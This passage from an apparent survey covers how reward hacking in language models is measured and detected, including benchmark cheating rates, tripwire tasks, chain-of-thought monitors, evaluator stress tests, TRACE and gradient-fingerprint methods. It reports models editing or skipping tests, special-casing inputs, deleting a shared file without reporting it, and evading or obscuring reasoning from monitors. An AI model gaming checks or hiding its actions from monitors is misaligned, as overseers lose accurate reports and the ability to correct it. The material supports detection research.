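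The method requires altered tests that are impossible to pass without cheating. An LLM wrote the changes, so the researchers checked them on SWE-bench, which consists of bug fixes in real software, by confirming that both the known correct solution and the unchanged program failed. They removed tasks where either one passed, which were 8.8% of one kind of altered task and 3.4% of another. They could not do this check on LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, because they had no standard solutions for it, so a very low cheating rate there may partly reflect faulty tasks.

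GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered answer, but on only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. Besides editing the tests, GPT-5 and o3 wrote special cases for particular inputs, counted how often a function had been called, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests.

These rates depended heavily on the prompt. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, changing the instructions cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. The strictest prompt instructed the model to stop and report a faulty test. The loosest required it to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the behavior counted as cheating may have been a choice between conflicting instructions. This conflict can't fully explain the cheating, because GPT-5 and o3 still cheated over 85% of the time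 when the researchers removed the requirement to pass. On SWE-bench, giving GPT-5 a formal way to hand the task back to a human lowered its rate from 54% to 9%.

Since every pass is a known cheat, the tasks are also useful for testing monitors. LLM monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the programs are more complex. However, impossible tasks cannot measure how often a model cheats when an honest solution exists. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) kept the problems solvable, made cheating easy, and compared three detection methods against human review. An LLM judge worked very well in clear cases, and hidden tests added little.

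### Rates for current models

Most of the models in these tests are now old, but the AI security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker with more current results in December 2026. The reward-hacking benchmark in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. It lists 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which draws on reporting by TechCrunch, adds 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

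*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. The test counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This definition of cheating is broader than opening an answer file, so the rates are not comparable with those from TextArena.

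Each of the 25 scenarios contributes up to 4 percentage points to a model's score. A model would score 4.0%, almost the same as the two Claude models, if it always cheated in one scenario and never in the others, or if it cheated in 4% of runs in every scenario. A single scenario could therefore account for the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but not for the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%.

iAfrica reports Gray Swan's statement that it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings. The company raised $40 million from investors led by Wing Venture Capital and Madrona, according to RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure*, and it does security evaluations for leading AI developers. PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes its co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. None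 of this shows that the results are biased, but OpenAI's model came first, so an independent repeat would be valuable. That would be difficult for outsiders because Gray Swan keeps its test items private to stop developers training on them.

### From testing a model to watching its training

A finished model's hack rate cannot be used to estimate what share of the accepted responses in its training run were hacks. Suppose 30% of the responses that the verifier accepts during training are hacks. If the developer then trains the model further on cleaner tasks, the model might hack in only 1% of test runs. Both figures would be correct, but they describe different policies on different tasks, so someone who saw only the 1% could not tell that the earlier reward was badly inflated.

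Countdown-Code shows the opposite mismatch. A test just before reinforcement learning would have found almost no hacking in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but the model later hacked nearly every problem.

Developers can plant loopholes in the training run itself to detect when the policy exploits them. Roth and colleagues suggest using their environments this way. EleutherAI plans to test a similar idea with what it calls canaries, which are easily hackable problems in an evaluation set that the developer checks as training proceeds. If a developer reserved 2% of each batch of 256 rollouts for such tasks, each step would include about five. By the same arithmetic as for audits, if the policy used the loophole 5% of the time, the developer would need 59 of these rollouts, or about 12 steps, for a 95% chance of catching it.

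If the planted hack in a tripwire task earns reward, the policy learns to hack. If it earns a penalty, the policy may learn to avoid planted loopholes but keep using real ones. Developers can avoid both problems by leaving tripwire rollouts out of the training update, though generating them still takes compute.

Tripwires also work only if a policy that exploits a real loophole tends to exploit the planted ones too. In EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiments, GPT-OSS 20B showed this tendency much more than Qwen 3 32B, which rarely used new exploits without being asked. A policy like the Qwen model could exploit a flaw in the real tests at almost every step and rarely trigger a tripwire.

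## Finding hacking in training logs and written reasoning

If a policy exploits a flaw in the real tests but none of the planted loopholes, the training log still contains its responses. The developer has no true score to compare them with, but can look for behaviors that earned reward and became more common during training. This requires some idea of what a good answer looks like.

### Searching a log by hand

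Wang and colleagues describe a search procedure based on their CHERRL runs. Suppose a model has trained for 600 steps on medical questions and the judge's scores have risen steadily. The developer starts by comparing responses from the beginning of the run with responses from the end. Many of the later responses end by telling the patient to "feel free to ask" more questions, which suggests that the judge may be rewarding the phrase.

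A short program can then count the answers that contain the phrase at a few widely spaced training steps. Suppose the phrase appears in 2% of answers at step 1, 3% at step 200, 55% at step 400 and 80% at step 600. The rise began between steps 200 and 400, so the developer counts again at steps 250, 300 and 350, and then every few steps around the point where the share starts to rise.

Finally, the developer reads high-scoring answers from before, during and after the rise. A phrase can spread for harmless reasons, so it helps to check whether answers with the phrase score higher than similar answers without it. Wang and colleagues ask for evidence that the habit was rare before the onset, rose sharply, and kept earning reward afterwards. If a hypothesis fails these checks, the developer drops it and tries another.

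The counts are objective, but the developer needs medical judgement to call the phrase a shortcut. Advice on when to see a doctor could spread in the same way and be a real improvement. In the terms of Moya and colleagues' proofs, the developer who makes this judgement rules out any labelling in which a polite closing makes a medical answer correct.

### An agent that does the search

Wang and colleagues automated this search with their Reward Hacking Detection Agent, a language model that can read rollouts, check for common signs of bias, run its own Python programs and keep track of its hypotheses. For each rollout, the agent received the training step, prompt, response, rubric and total score. The researchers withheld the ordinary judge's score, the bias bonus and the onset dates from it.

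They tested the agent on the six CHERRL runs that produced hacking. For comparison, they gave the same files to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on several models. They also tried two simpler monitors, which both read the policy's written reasoning and answers, and one also saw the scores. The table shows the onset step that each detector reported. The total error is the sum of a detector's distances from the reference onsets, which come from CHERRL's threshold rule.

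| Detector | VerInstruct self-praise | VerInstruct lexical | VerInstruct format | HealthBench lexical | HealthBench tone | HealthBench self-praise | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference onset | 478 | 116 | 301 | 91 | 68 | 460 | |
| Detection agent (Qwen3.5-plus) | 482 | 132 | 383 | 86 | 75 | 454 | 120 |
| Detection agent (Qwen3.5-397B) | 489 | 157 | 385 | 76 | 83 | 459 | 167 |
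| Claude Code (Qwen3.5-plus) | 490 | 220 | 341 | 96 | 91 | 474 | 198 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet) | 463 | 218 | 437 | 93 | 68 | 446 | 269 |
| Claude Code (Opus) | 470 | 151 | 121 | 110 | 90 | 450 | 274 |
| Claude Code (Haiku) | 490 | 150 | 331 | 100 | 101 | 158 | 420 |
| Reasoning monitor | 332 | 169 | 283 | missed | missed | missed | 217 on three runs |
| Reasoning monitor with scores | 290 | 190 | 263 | missed | missed | missed | 300 on three runs |

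The better version of the agent was off by 20 steps on average. Most of its total error came from the format run, where its date was 82 steps late but still inside the reference interval of 301 to 443.

The evidence that the specialised agent beats a general one is weaker than the totals make it look. The fairest comparison is with Claude Code running on the same model, Qwen3.5-plus. Claude Code's total error was 198 and the agent's was 120, but the VerInstruct lexical run accounts for the whole difference. Without that run, Claude Code would be slightly ahead, with an error of 94 against the agent's 104. If only distances outside the reference intervals count, the agent does better, with a total of 11 steps against Claude Code's 80, but 59 of those 80 also come from the lexical run.

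A detector can also date a hack correctly but misidentify what the hack is. In the HealthBench self-praise run, the Qwen3.5-397B version of the agent was only one step off, but it described the shortcut as a formatting template. A developer who responded by changing how the judge scores formatting would have left the self-praise bonus in place.

The agent needed enough tool calls to examine the middle of a run. With very few, it often placed the onset of hacking near the end of training, when the shortcut had become obvious. In an exploratory test with another model, the agent compared little more than the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct lexical run and reported the onset at step 631 instead of step 116.

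All six runs contained hacking, so this test cannot measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm. The planted biases were also unusually easy to see in the scores. The ordinary judge's scale stopped at 1, so any response with a total above 1 must have received the bonus, and reading the highest-scoring responses would quickly reveal the planted feature. A judge's slight preference for some phrase would be much harder to see.

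The agent also searched each log after training had finished, when it could compare the onset of hacking with later steps. A developer watching a live run has only the log up to the current step. But a search with Qwen3.5-plus cost about five cents, so a developer could afford to repeat it many times during training.

### Why judging rollouts singly misses gradual drift

Both reasoning monitors missed the hacking in all three HealthBench runs, and seeing the scores did not help. They sampled 16 evenly spaced steps, looked at three responses from each, and judged each step separately.

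A medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" is unremarkable at both step 1 and step 600 of training, but the number of answers that end that way changes between those steps. A monitor that judges each answer on its own cannot detect this change, and one strict enough to flag the phrase would also flag honest answers from the start of the run. The developer has to compare answers across steps to find the drift.

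The monitors also read only about 100,000 tokens per run, compared with 1.7 million for the agent, which may explain some of the misses. Across repeated trials on four of the runs, the onset reported by the monitor without scores typically had a standard deviation of about 160 steps, compared with about 8 for the agent.

Reading the policy's reasoning may not have helped much because the reasoning contained no plan to exploit the reward. A model can pick up a closing phrase through reinforcement without reasoning about it. Cheating on a programming task is more likely to show up in the written reasoning, since the model often has to work out how to get past the tests.

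### Monitoring the chain of thought

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer or act. In chain-of-thought monitoring, another language model reads this text for signs of hacking, usually together with the model's actions. The text can help show whether the model was hacking when its actions alone are ambiguous. For example, a model might write a program that skips a test because the test is irrelevant or because the model could not solve the problem, and it sometimes states which in its reasoning.

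*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) describes the use of this method at OpenAI during the training of what was then the company's most advanced model. The model was being trained to write code that passed a set of tests. It learned to exit the program before all the tests had run, or to raise an exception that made the testing software skip them. The model came to use both tricks in nearly every training environment, until staff fixed the bugs.

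GPT-4o, a weaker model, served as the monitor. One version saw the reasoning and the actions, and the other saw only the actions. Once the researchers knew about the two tricks, they could find them with a simple text search, which gave them a reference for scoring the monitors:

| Monitor | Early exits caught | Skipped tests caught | Both | Approximate precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
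| Reasoning and actions | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The figures here understate precision because the monitors flagged any kind of cheating, while the text search detected only two kinds. If a monitor correctly flagged a model for copying the expected answers out of a test file, that flag counted as a mistake. The monitors did flag hacks outside those two kinds, including one in which the model decompiled leftover files containing the reference solution.

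The 95% figure covers only two common hacks that a text search can find. The researchers knew of few hacks that the monitor missed, but the figure does not measure how many unknown ones it missed. The monitor was useful in practice because it flagged the skipped tests before the staff noticed them. The paper also tested penalizing flagged reasoning, which can teach a model to hide its intentions.

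### How readable reasoning had become by 2026

Later work measures monitorability, which is how well a monitor can infer what a model did from the evidence it sees. A widely used set of tests comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues (2025). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports results for the model that OpenAI released that September, describes three types of test:

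- In an intervention test, researchers change something, such as adding a hint to the prompt, and the monitor judges whether the change influenced the answer.
- In a process test, a problem has only a few possible solution paths, and the monitor has to detect the steps that the model took.
- In an outcome-property test, researchers can measure some property of the result, such as whether the code cheats, and the monitor predicts it.

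Intervention tests are hard to score because a model given a hint may pass without needing it. If a model passes 40% of the time without the hint and 80% with it, the hint must be responsible for at least half of the passes with the hint. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by dividing the share of those passes that the monitor flags by the share that must be due to the hint, and caps the result at 1. A monitor that flags 40% of the passes would score 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. However, the formula does not check whether the monitor flagged the right passes, so in this example a monitor that flagged half of them at random would get a perfect score.

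OpenAI's summary measure, g-mean², also accounts for false alarms. It multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, while one that catches 90% of hacks and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.855.

OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also served as the monitor. As in 2025, monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions. But Astra's behaviour was harder to infer than Sol's for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty, and shorter chains are generally harder to monitor. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of thought.

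Length did not explain everything. In a test with impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, whereas Sol described bypassing a restriction more explicitly. OpenAI does not regard Astra's descriptions as proof of deliberate concealment. Sol's more explicit descriptions also caused some false alarms, because the monitor flagged runs in which Sol had tried a hack and then removed it. Developers would make the same mistake if they counted every mention of a hack in the reasoning as a hack.

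Astra did better than Sol when the monitor saw only actions, but this was not always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more often because Astra hid the figures in conspicuous encoded comments.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that monitorability has decreased and calls for auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. It also says that the findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol in OpenAI's evaluations. Both points matter for judging how dangerous the model is, but the decline also appeared in the tests described above, where nobody had told the model to hide anything.

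OpenAI monitors all of Astra's tool use, including in training. For a developer that does this, the bigger concern is that the readability of the model's reasoning may change during a run. OpenAI found that Astra became better able to control what it wrote in its chain of thought over reinforcement learning, although the company is fairly confident that it did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. More control does not necessarily mean less monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on what the models had to control and on the monitoring test. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked g-mean² during training and presents better monitorability as a by-product of RLVR. The direction of change may therefore differ between runs, so a developer has to measure it.

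OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need no written reasoning. But *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks where the model needed its reasoning to reach the answer. For example, a model might need to write out a calculation but never mention the hint that made it choose one result over another.

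### Stress-testing the evaluator

Some hacks, such as using a layout that raises the judge's score, leave no useful written reasoning. A developer can test for these hacks by changing an answer's form but not its content, then scoring it again. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026) developed this idea for both game-playing agents and language models in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*.

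For each answer from a language model, they make five versions with a different layout, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headings. The length stays within 5% of the original. They also make five versions that keep the layout but paraphrase the content or extract its key information. The judge scores them all, and the researchers calculate

form share = score lost by changing form ÷ (score lost by changing form + score lost by changing content)

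They flag an answer if the form share is above 0.6. In their example of a good summary, the judge's score fell by 0.08 when the form changed and by 0.15 when the content changed. The form share is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.15), or about 0.35, so they don't flag it.

Their example of a hacked answer lost 0.31 when its form changed but gained 0.12 when its content changed. This gives a form share of about 1.6, although the measure is supposed to run from 0 to 1. The answer is clearly suspicious, but the ratio can't be read as a share in this case.

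The test assumes that layout should not affect the score, which is not part of the reward. This assumption is reasonable for a summary but doubtful for a set of instructions, where numbered steps can improve the answer. The detector was slightly less accurate on instruction following. The rewriting also has to preserve meaning. Automatic checks passed 94.2% of the changes in form, and human reviewers agreed that the meaning was the same in 87% of a sample.

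Akter and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 responses that people had labelled, about 17% of which exploited the judge. The abstract gives a precision of 74.2% and a recall (the share of hacked responses caught) of 78.6%, but elsewhere the paper gives 71.7% and 75.2% for the full system. Besides the stress test, the full system tracks how well the judge agrees with human ratings and checks whether written reasoning is valid. Removing the stress test lowered the system's F1 score from 0.734 to 0.694, which suggests that the other parts account for much of its performance.

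The paper reports that, in runs with ten checkpoints, warnings came a median of three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality. This figure needs some caution because the paper's main examples of early detection are at checkpoints 3 and 4, but its stated procedure uses the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarms during them. A developer who followed the procedure would not have received those warnings.

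Changing an answer's form does not expose hacks like fabricated citations, which are just as false in a paragraph as in a bulleted list. The stress test alone caught 18% of fabricated citations, 14% of confident false claims and 12% of answers that agreed with the user to flatter them. The full system caught 71% to 75% of these, mainly by detecting that the judge's scores were diverging from human ratings. Detecting this requires human ratings, which developers usually lack.

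### From flags to a hacking rate

Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest rollouts. If 1% of 10,000 rollouts are hacks, it catches 90 of the 100 hacks and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 honest rollouts. Only 90 of the 585 flagged rollouts, or about 15%, are hacks. The same monitor scores 0.855 on g-mean², a measure that does not depend on how common hacks are.

Precision is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common hacking was in the data used to measure it. In the stress-test study, where about 17% of responses were hacks, a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6% imply a false-alarm rate of about 5.6%. With the same error rates and only 1% hacks, precision would fall to about 12%. Baker and colleagues likewise attribute their monitors' fairly high precision to how common the two hacks had become.

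Although most of the flags are wrong, they can still give a good estimate of the total. Let h be the true share of hacks, d the monitor's detection rate and a its false-alarm rate. The share of rollouts that it flags, f, is

f = h × d + (1 − h) × a

Rearranging this gives

h = (f − a) ÷ (d − a)

In the example, f is 5.85%, so the estimate is (5.85 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or 1%, which is correct. The formula needs a monitor that flags hacks more often than honest work, because otherwise d − a is zero or negative. It also needs a large sample when hacks are rare. With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the hacking rate. With the 51,000 rollouts of the LeetCode run, it would be about 0.12 points.

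### When the monitor's error rates drift

The correction is only as good as its values for d and a, which usually come from tests done before or early in training. Suppose that hacking later rises to 20% of rollouts, while the policy's hacks become harder to recognise and the detection rate falls to 40%. The false-alarm rate stays at 5%. The monitor now flags

0.20 × 40% + 0.80 × 5% = 12%

of rollouts. A developer who still uses the old detection rate gets (12 − 5) ÷ (90 − 5), or about 8%. This is less than half the true rate. The correct detection rate would give (12 − 5) ÷ (40 − 5), or 20%. The developer can see that hacking has increased, but not by how much. If detection had fallen to 10%, the monitor would flag 6% of rollouts, and the estimate would be 1.2%, almost the same as at the start.

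Changes in the false-alarm rate matter too, especially when hacks are rare. If 1% of rollouts are hacks and the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 6%, a correction that still assumes 5% gives an estimate of about 2.2%, more than double the true rate.

Akter and colleagues measured such a shift when they fine-tuned models to evade their stress test. Recall fell from 78.6% to 68.7%, and the false alarm rate rose from 5.1% to 12.3%. If 17% of responses were hacks, correcting with the old rates would give an estimate of about 23%, so evasion can make the estimate too high as well as too low.

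Collecting more flags from the same monitor cannot correct this, because a change in the flag rate could come from the hacking rate or from either error rate. The developer needs to audit some rollouts, including ones the monitor did not flag. In the example where hacking rose to 20%, about 14% of the unflagged rollouts are hacks, so an expert who checked 50 of them at random would expect to find about seven. If the old error rates still held and the true rate were 8%, the expert would expect to find none or one.

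## Signals from the model's effort, probabilities and activations

A model that copies a leaked answer can write the same solution as one that solved the problem, so a monitor that reads only the text may be unable to tell them apart. A developer can also examine how early the model could have answered, the probability it gave each word, and its activations, which are the numbers that pass between its layers as it writes. These quantities don't reveal which answers are correct, because Moya and colleagues' proofs cover them too. Each detector therefore also needs either an assumption about honest work or some labelled examples.

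### How early the answer is ready

Copying a leaked answer usually takes less work than solving the problem. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a test based on this difference. TRACE cuts off the policy's written reasoning at several points and makes the policy answer immediately. In mathematics, it samples five answers at each cut and scores them with the training verifier. A policy that needs its reasoning should rarely pass until the reasoning is nearly complete, whereas one that uses a loophole may pass almost from the start.

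The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning that was kept. Suppose two responses give these results:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Copied answer | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Each strip under the curve is 0.25 wide, and its height is the average of the rewards at its two ends. The honest solution scores 0.25 × (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7), or 0.275. The copied answer scores 0.25 × (0.7 + 0.9 + 1 + 1), or 0.90. TRACE flags a response that scores higher than the average for the policy before training, on the assumption that this policy was not hacking.

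Wang and colleagues tested this on models with up to 14 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematics and programming problems with planted loopholes. In mathematics, either the prompt disguised the correct answer as a problem number or the verifier accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt included a solution and told the model not to use it, or the verifier accepted any program containing the word "else". To find out which answers depended on a leaked solution, they replaced the leaked solution with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed.

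One model trained with the negative-number loophole calculated 115,200 in its reasoning and then answered −115,200. The reasoning contained almost nothing a monitor could flag. But when the researchers forced such models to answer early, the models still gave negative numbers, and those answers passed.

The paper reports that TRACE achieved gains in F1 of over 65% in mathematics against a monitor with 72 billion parameters, and over 30% in code against one with 32 billion. In another test, a single model answered problems with and without leaked answers. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the reasoning monitors. In code, it reached about 0.6, compared with less than 0.1. The monitors were Qwen2.5 models from 2024, so TRACE's advantage over a current monitor could be smaller.

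The researchers also used TRACE to look for the loophole. They divided responses into two groups by score and asked an LLM to compare them, and it correctly identified the problem numbers as the loophole. However, the researchers had told the LLM in the prompt that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question, so the result is weak evidence that the method could discover a loophole nobody knew about.

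### When honest work is also quick

A policy may have already learned the answer to an easy or famous problem. Suppose it passes 80% of the time with no reasoning and every time at each later cut. Its TRACE score would be 0.25 × (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 0.975, which is higher than the copied answer's score. A reader therefore cannot tell from the curve whether the model remembered the answer or copied it from the prompt.

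The threshold gives some protection because the policy mostly solves the easiest problems before training, so its average score already reflects fairly quick work. But problems can become easier for the policy during training, especially if it sees them many times. Wang and colleagues also warn that a model may overthink, meaning it keeps writing after it has found the answer. This raises the score because more of the reasoning comes after the point where the model could already pass. They suggest measuring how much the score rises on clean problems and adjusting the threshold, but they did not test this.

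In the TRACE experiments, the scores of models trained without loopholes stayed flat, and in one GRPO run the score fell. This is encouraging, but in the mathematics experiments the researchers chose hard problems and tested the models only on problems held out from training. A developer who applied TRACE to a training set full of easy or repeated problems could get many more false alarms.

TRACE can also miss hacks. If the starting policy already uses leaked answers, the threshold will be too high. TRACE can also miss loopholes that take work to exploit. For example, when the researchers disguised the answer 12 as 3 × 3 + 3, models took longer to learn the hack. They also had to write out the calculation, which made the hack easier for a reasoning monitor to catch. One small model stopped writing any reasoning once the word "else" was enough to pass, so neither TRACE nor the monitor had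 any reasoning to analyse.

A developer would have to generate new answers at each cut, so ten cuts with five answers each would require 50 short answers for every rollout tested. That is practical for a sample of rollouts but would take a lot of compute for a whole run.

### The policy's own probabilities

For tasks judged by a rubric, Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. They show the policy the rubric and have it write ten answers to each of 300 evaluation prompts. They then calculate how probable the same policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in view:

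gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with the rubric

Both averages are per token, so longer answers don't automatically get lower values. Suppose the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, a gap of −0.3. If training raises the first average to −0.7 and leaves the second unchanged, the gap shrinks to −0.1. The policy has become more likely to write, without seeing the rubric, the kind of answer it writes when it can see it.

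If the policy is instead learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, training doesn't particularly push it towards those answers, so the gap should stop closing or widen again. This reasoning works only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. Mahmoud's team checked this in the two runs with the weak training judge. Their panel of three frontier models gave these answers average scores of 0.75 to 0.83 in medicine and 0.65 to 0.69 in science throughout training. The policy's answers without the rubric never came close to those scores.

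In all four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training and then levelled off or reversed while the training reward kept rising, whereas with the strong judge it improved until the end. The checkpoint with the best gap was always within 100 steps of the one the panel scored highest.

This suggests a stopping rule of keeping the checkpoint where the gap is closest to zero. In medical runs with the weak judge and policies of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, checkpoints chosen this way scored at most 0.13% below the best panel score. Checkpoints chosen for the highest training reward scored between 0.45% and 1.81% below it. Using the gap therefore led to better checkpoints, but the improvement in panel score was small. A developer also has to train past the peak to recognise it.

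The correlations slightly overstate how informative the gap is, because two measurements that both rise during most of training will correlate strongly even if one is a poor guide to small changes in the other. The agreement between the peaks is better evidence that the gap is informative.

The gap also stops closing when a policy that isn't hacking has learned all it can from the training data. A plateau is therefore a reason to stop training, but not proof of hacking. The gap could also widen if the policy found a good way of answering that differed from its rubric-guided answers. Mahmoud and colleagues considered whether longer answers might explain the results. Answers grew more with the weak judge, where the gap stalled, than with the strong judge, where it kept closing, so longer answers alone don't close the gap.

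A more serious limit is that the gap misses whatever the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing even though judges working without a rubric rated the final answers about one point lower overall than the base model's on a seven-point scale. A developer following the stopping rule would have kept training.

### Gradient fingerprints

The self-internalization gap describes the policy's average behaviour, so it cannot identify individual hacked rollouts. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) try to identify them with a method called GRIFT, in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*. For each response, they calculate the gradient that would make the model more likely to write it again. They expect this gradient to differ between responses where the model worked out the answer and responses where it wrote an explanation to fit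 a hint.

A full gradient has one number for each of the model's parameters. The researchers therefore attach small sets of trainable parameters, called LoRA adapters, to the five layers where the model's representations change most. To get a response's fingerprint, they calculate the gradient for the adapters only, compress it to 1,024 numbers with a random projection, and scale it to length 1.

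K-means clustering then divides the fingerprints into two groups. A strong LLM labels the 16 responses nearest the centre of each group as hacks or honest work, without being told what the loophole is. The group with more responses labelled honest becomes the honest group. Each remaining response gets a score based on which centre its fingerprint is closer to.

GRIFT was tested on the TRACE mathematics and coding tasks with leaked answers, and on AR-LSAT, a set of multiple-choice logic questions based on law-school admission tests. On both logic and code, GRIFT reached an F1 of about 80%, compared with about 60% for TRACE. Reasoning monitors reached about 40% on logic and 10% on code. In mathematics, GRIFT scored 0.77 at step 5 of training and 0.67 at step 15, but only 0.16 at step 20, when over 90% of responses were hacks. K-means tends to produce groups of similar size, so it works badly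 when nearly all responses belong in one group.

F1 is hard to interpret when hacks are common, and about 81% of responses on the coding task were hacks by step 300. If hacks are the positive class, a detector that flagged every response at that step would score about 0.90. GRIFT's lead over TRACE is therefore more informative than the 80% score.

The labels for the logic questions are also unusual. A response counts as a hack if it chooses the right option but GPT-5 judges the reasoning faulty. An honest attempt with one bad step and a lucky choice would therefore count as a hack. These labels may help find poor reasoning, but they cover much more than deliberate use of a loophole.

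Clustering can also cause false alarms. K-means produces two groups even when a run contains no hacks, and GRIFT then labels the less honest-looking group as hacking. The groups could instead reflect two kinds of problem or two ways of solving them. Before using the scores, a developer should check that the supposed hacks are real.

The honest group needs checking too. On code, the LLM judged nearly all the examples it read from this group to be honest, but the test with wrong hints showed that only 55% to 59% of the group was honest. Counting the responses in each group would therefore give a poor estimate of the amount of hacking.

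Wang and colleagues also used the scores to choose training data. They stopped reinforcement learning before hacking took over, sampled new answers, and kept those that passed. They then fine-tuned the model on a subset chosen at random, by TRACE or by GRIFT. The table shows accuracy on the real task, as a percentage:

| Training | Mathematics | Code | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without loopholes | 48.4 | 36.5 | not available |
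| Reinforcement learning with loopholes, no filtering | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Checkpoint before fine-tuning | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Fine-tuned on a random subset | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Fine-tuned on a subset chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuned on a subset chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |

In mathematics, 88% of the answers that GRIFT selected passed the test with wrong hints, compared with 71% for TRACE. GRIFT gave the best result on all three tasks, but its lead over TRACE was small in mathematics (about nine of 440 test problems) and logic (about seven of 230). On code, GRIFT was the only filter that improved on the starting checkpoint. The model still fell well short of one trained without loopholes.

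The computation time is uncertain. The paper reports an average of 2.82 minutes per sample, which seems very slow for one gradient calculation on a small model and may be the time for a larger batch. If each sample did take that long, the 51,000 rollouts in the LeetCode run would need about 100 days of computation.

### Labels that come from the model, and labels that come from its behaviour

Using activations takes less extra computation because the model already computes them as it writes. A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input. It has to be trained on labelled examples, and the choice of labels determines what it detects.

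Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and a control version on ordinary instructions. They then trained sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations as combinations of a few active features, on both versions. They trained a linear classifier on these features, labeling each response by the version that wrote it. The classifier scores each token, and the monitor flags a response if the average score across its tokens and the monitored layers is at least 0.5.

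The researchers tested this on Qwen, Llama and Falcon models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned further versions on data containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples, none of which the monitor had seen. The monitor's F1 against GPT-4o's judgments of the answers ranged from 0.76 to 0.96 for versions trained on some hacking data. The signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama, but grew towards the end in Qwen.

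These labels are easy to collect, but they can be wrong about individual responses. If the version trained to hack gives the correct capital of France, the classifier still trains on that answer as an example of hacking. The classifier can also learn any other difference between the two versions, such as a tone or layout that was common in one training set. The monitor's average score rose with the share of hacking data, but this would also happen if it recognised traces of the training data instead of hacking. The comparison with GPT-4o is better evidence, although it relies on one LLM's judgment. The monitor will probably flag some honest answers from a model trained on hacks.

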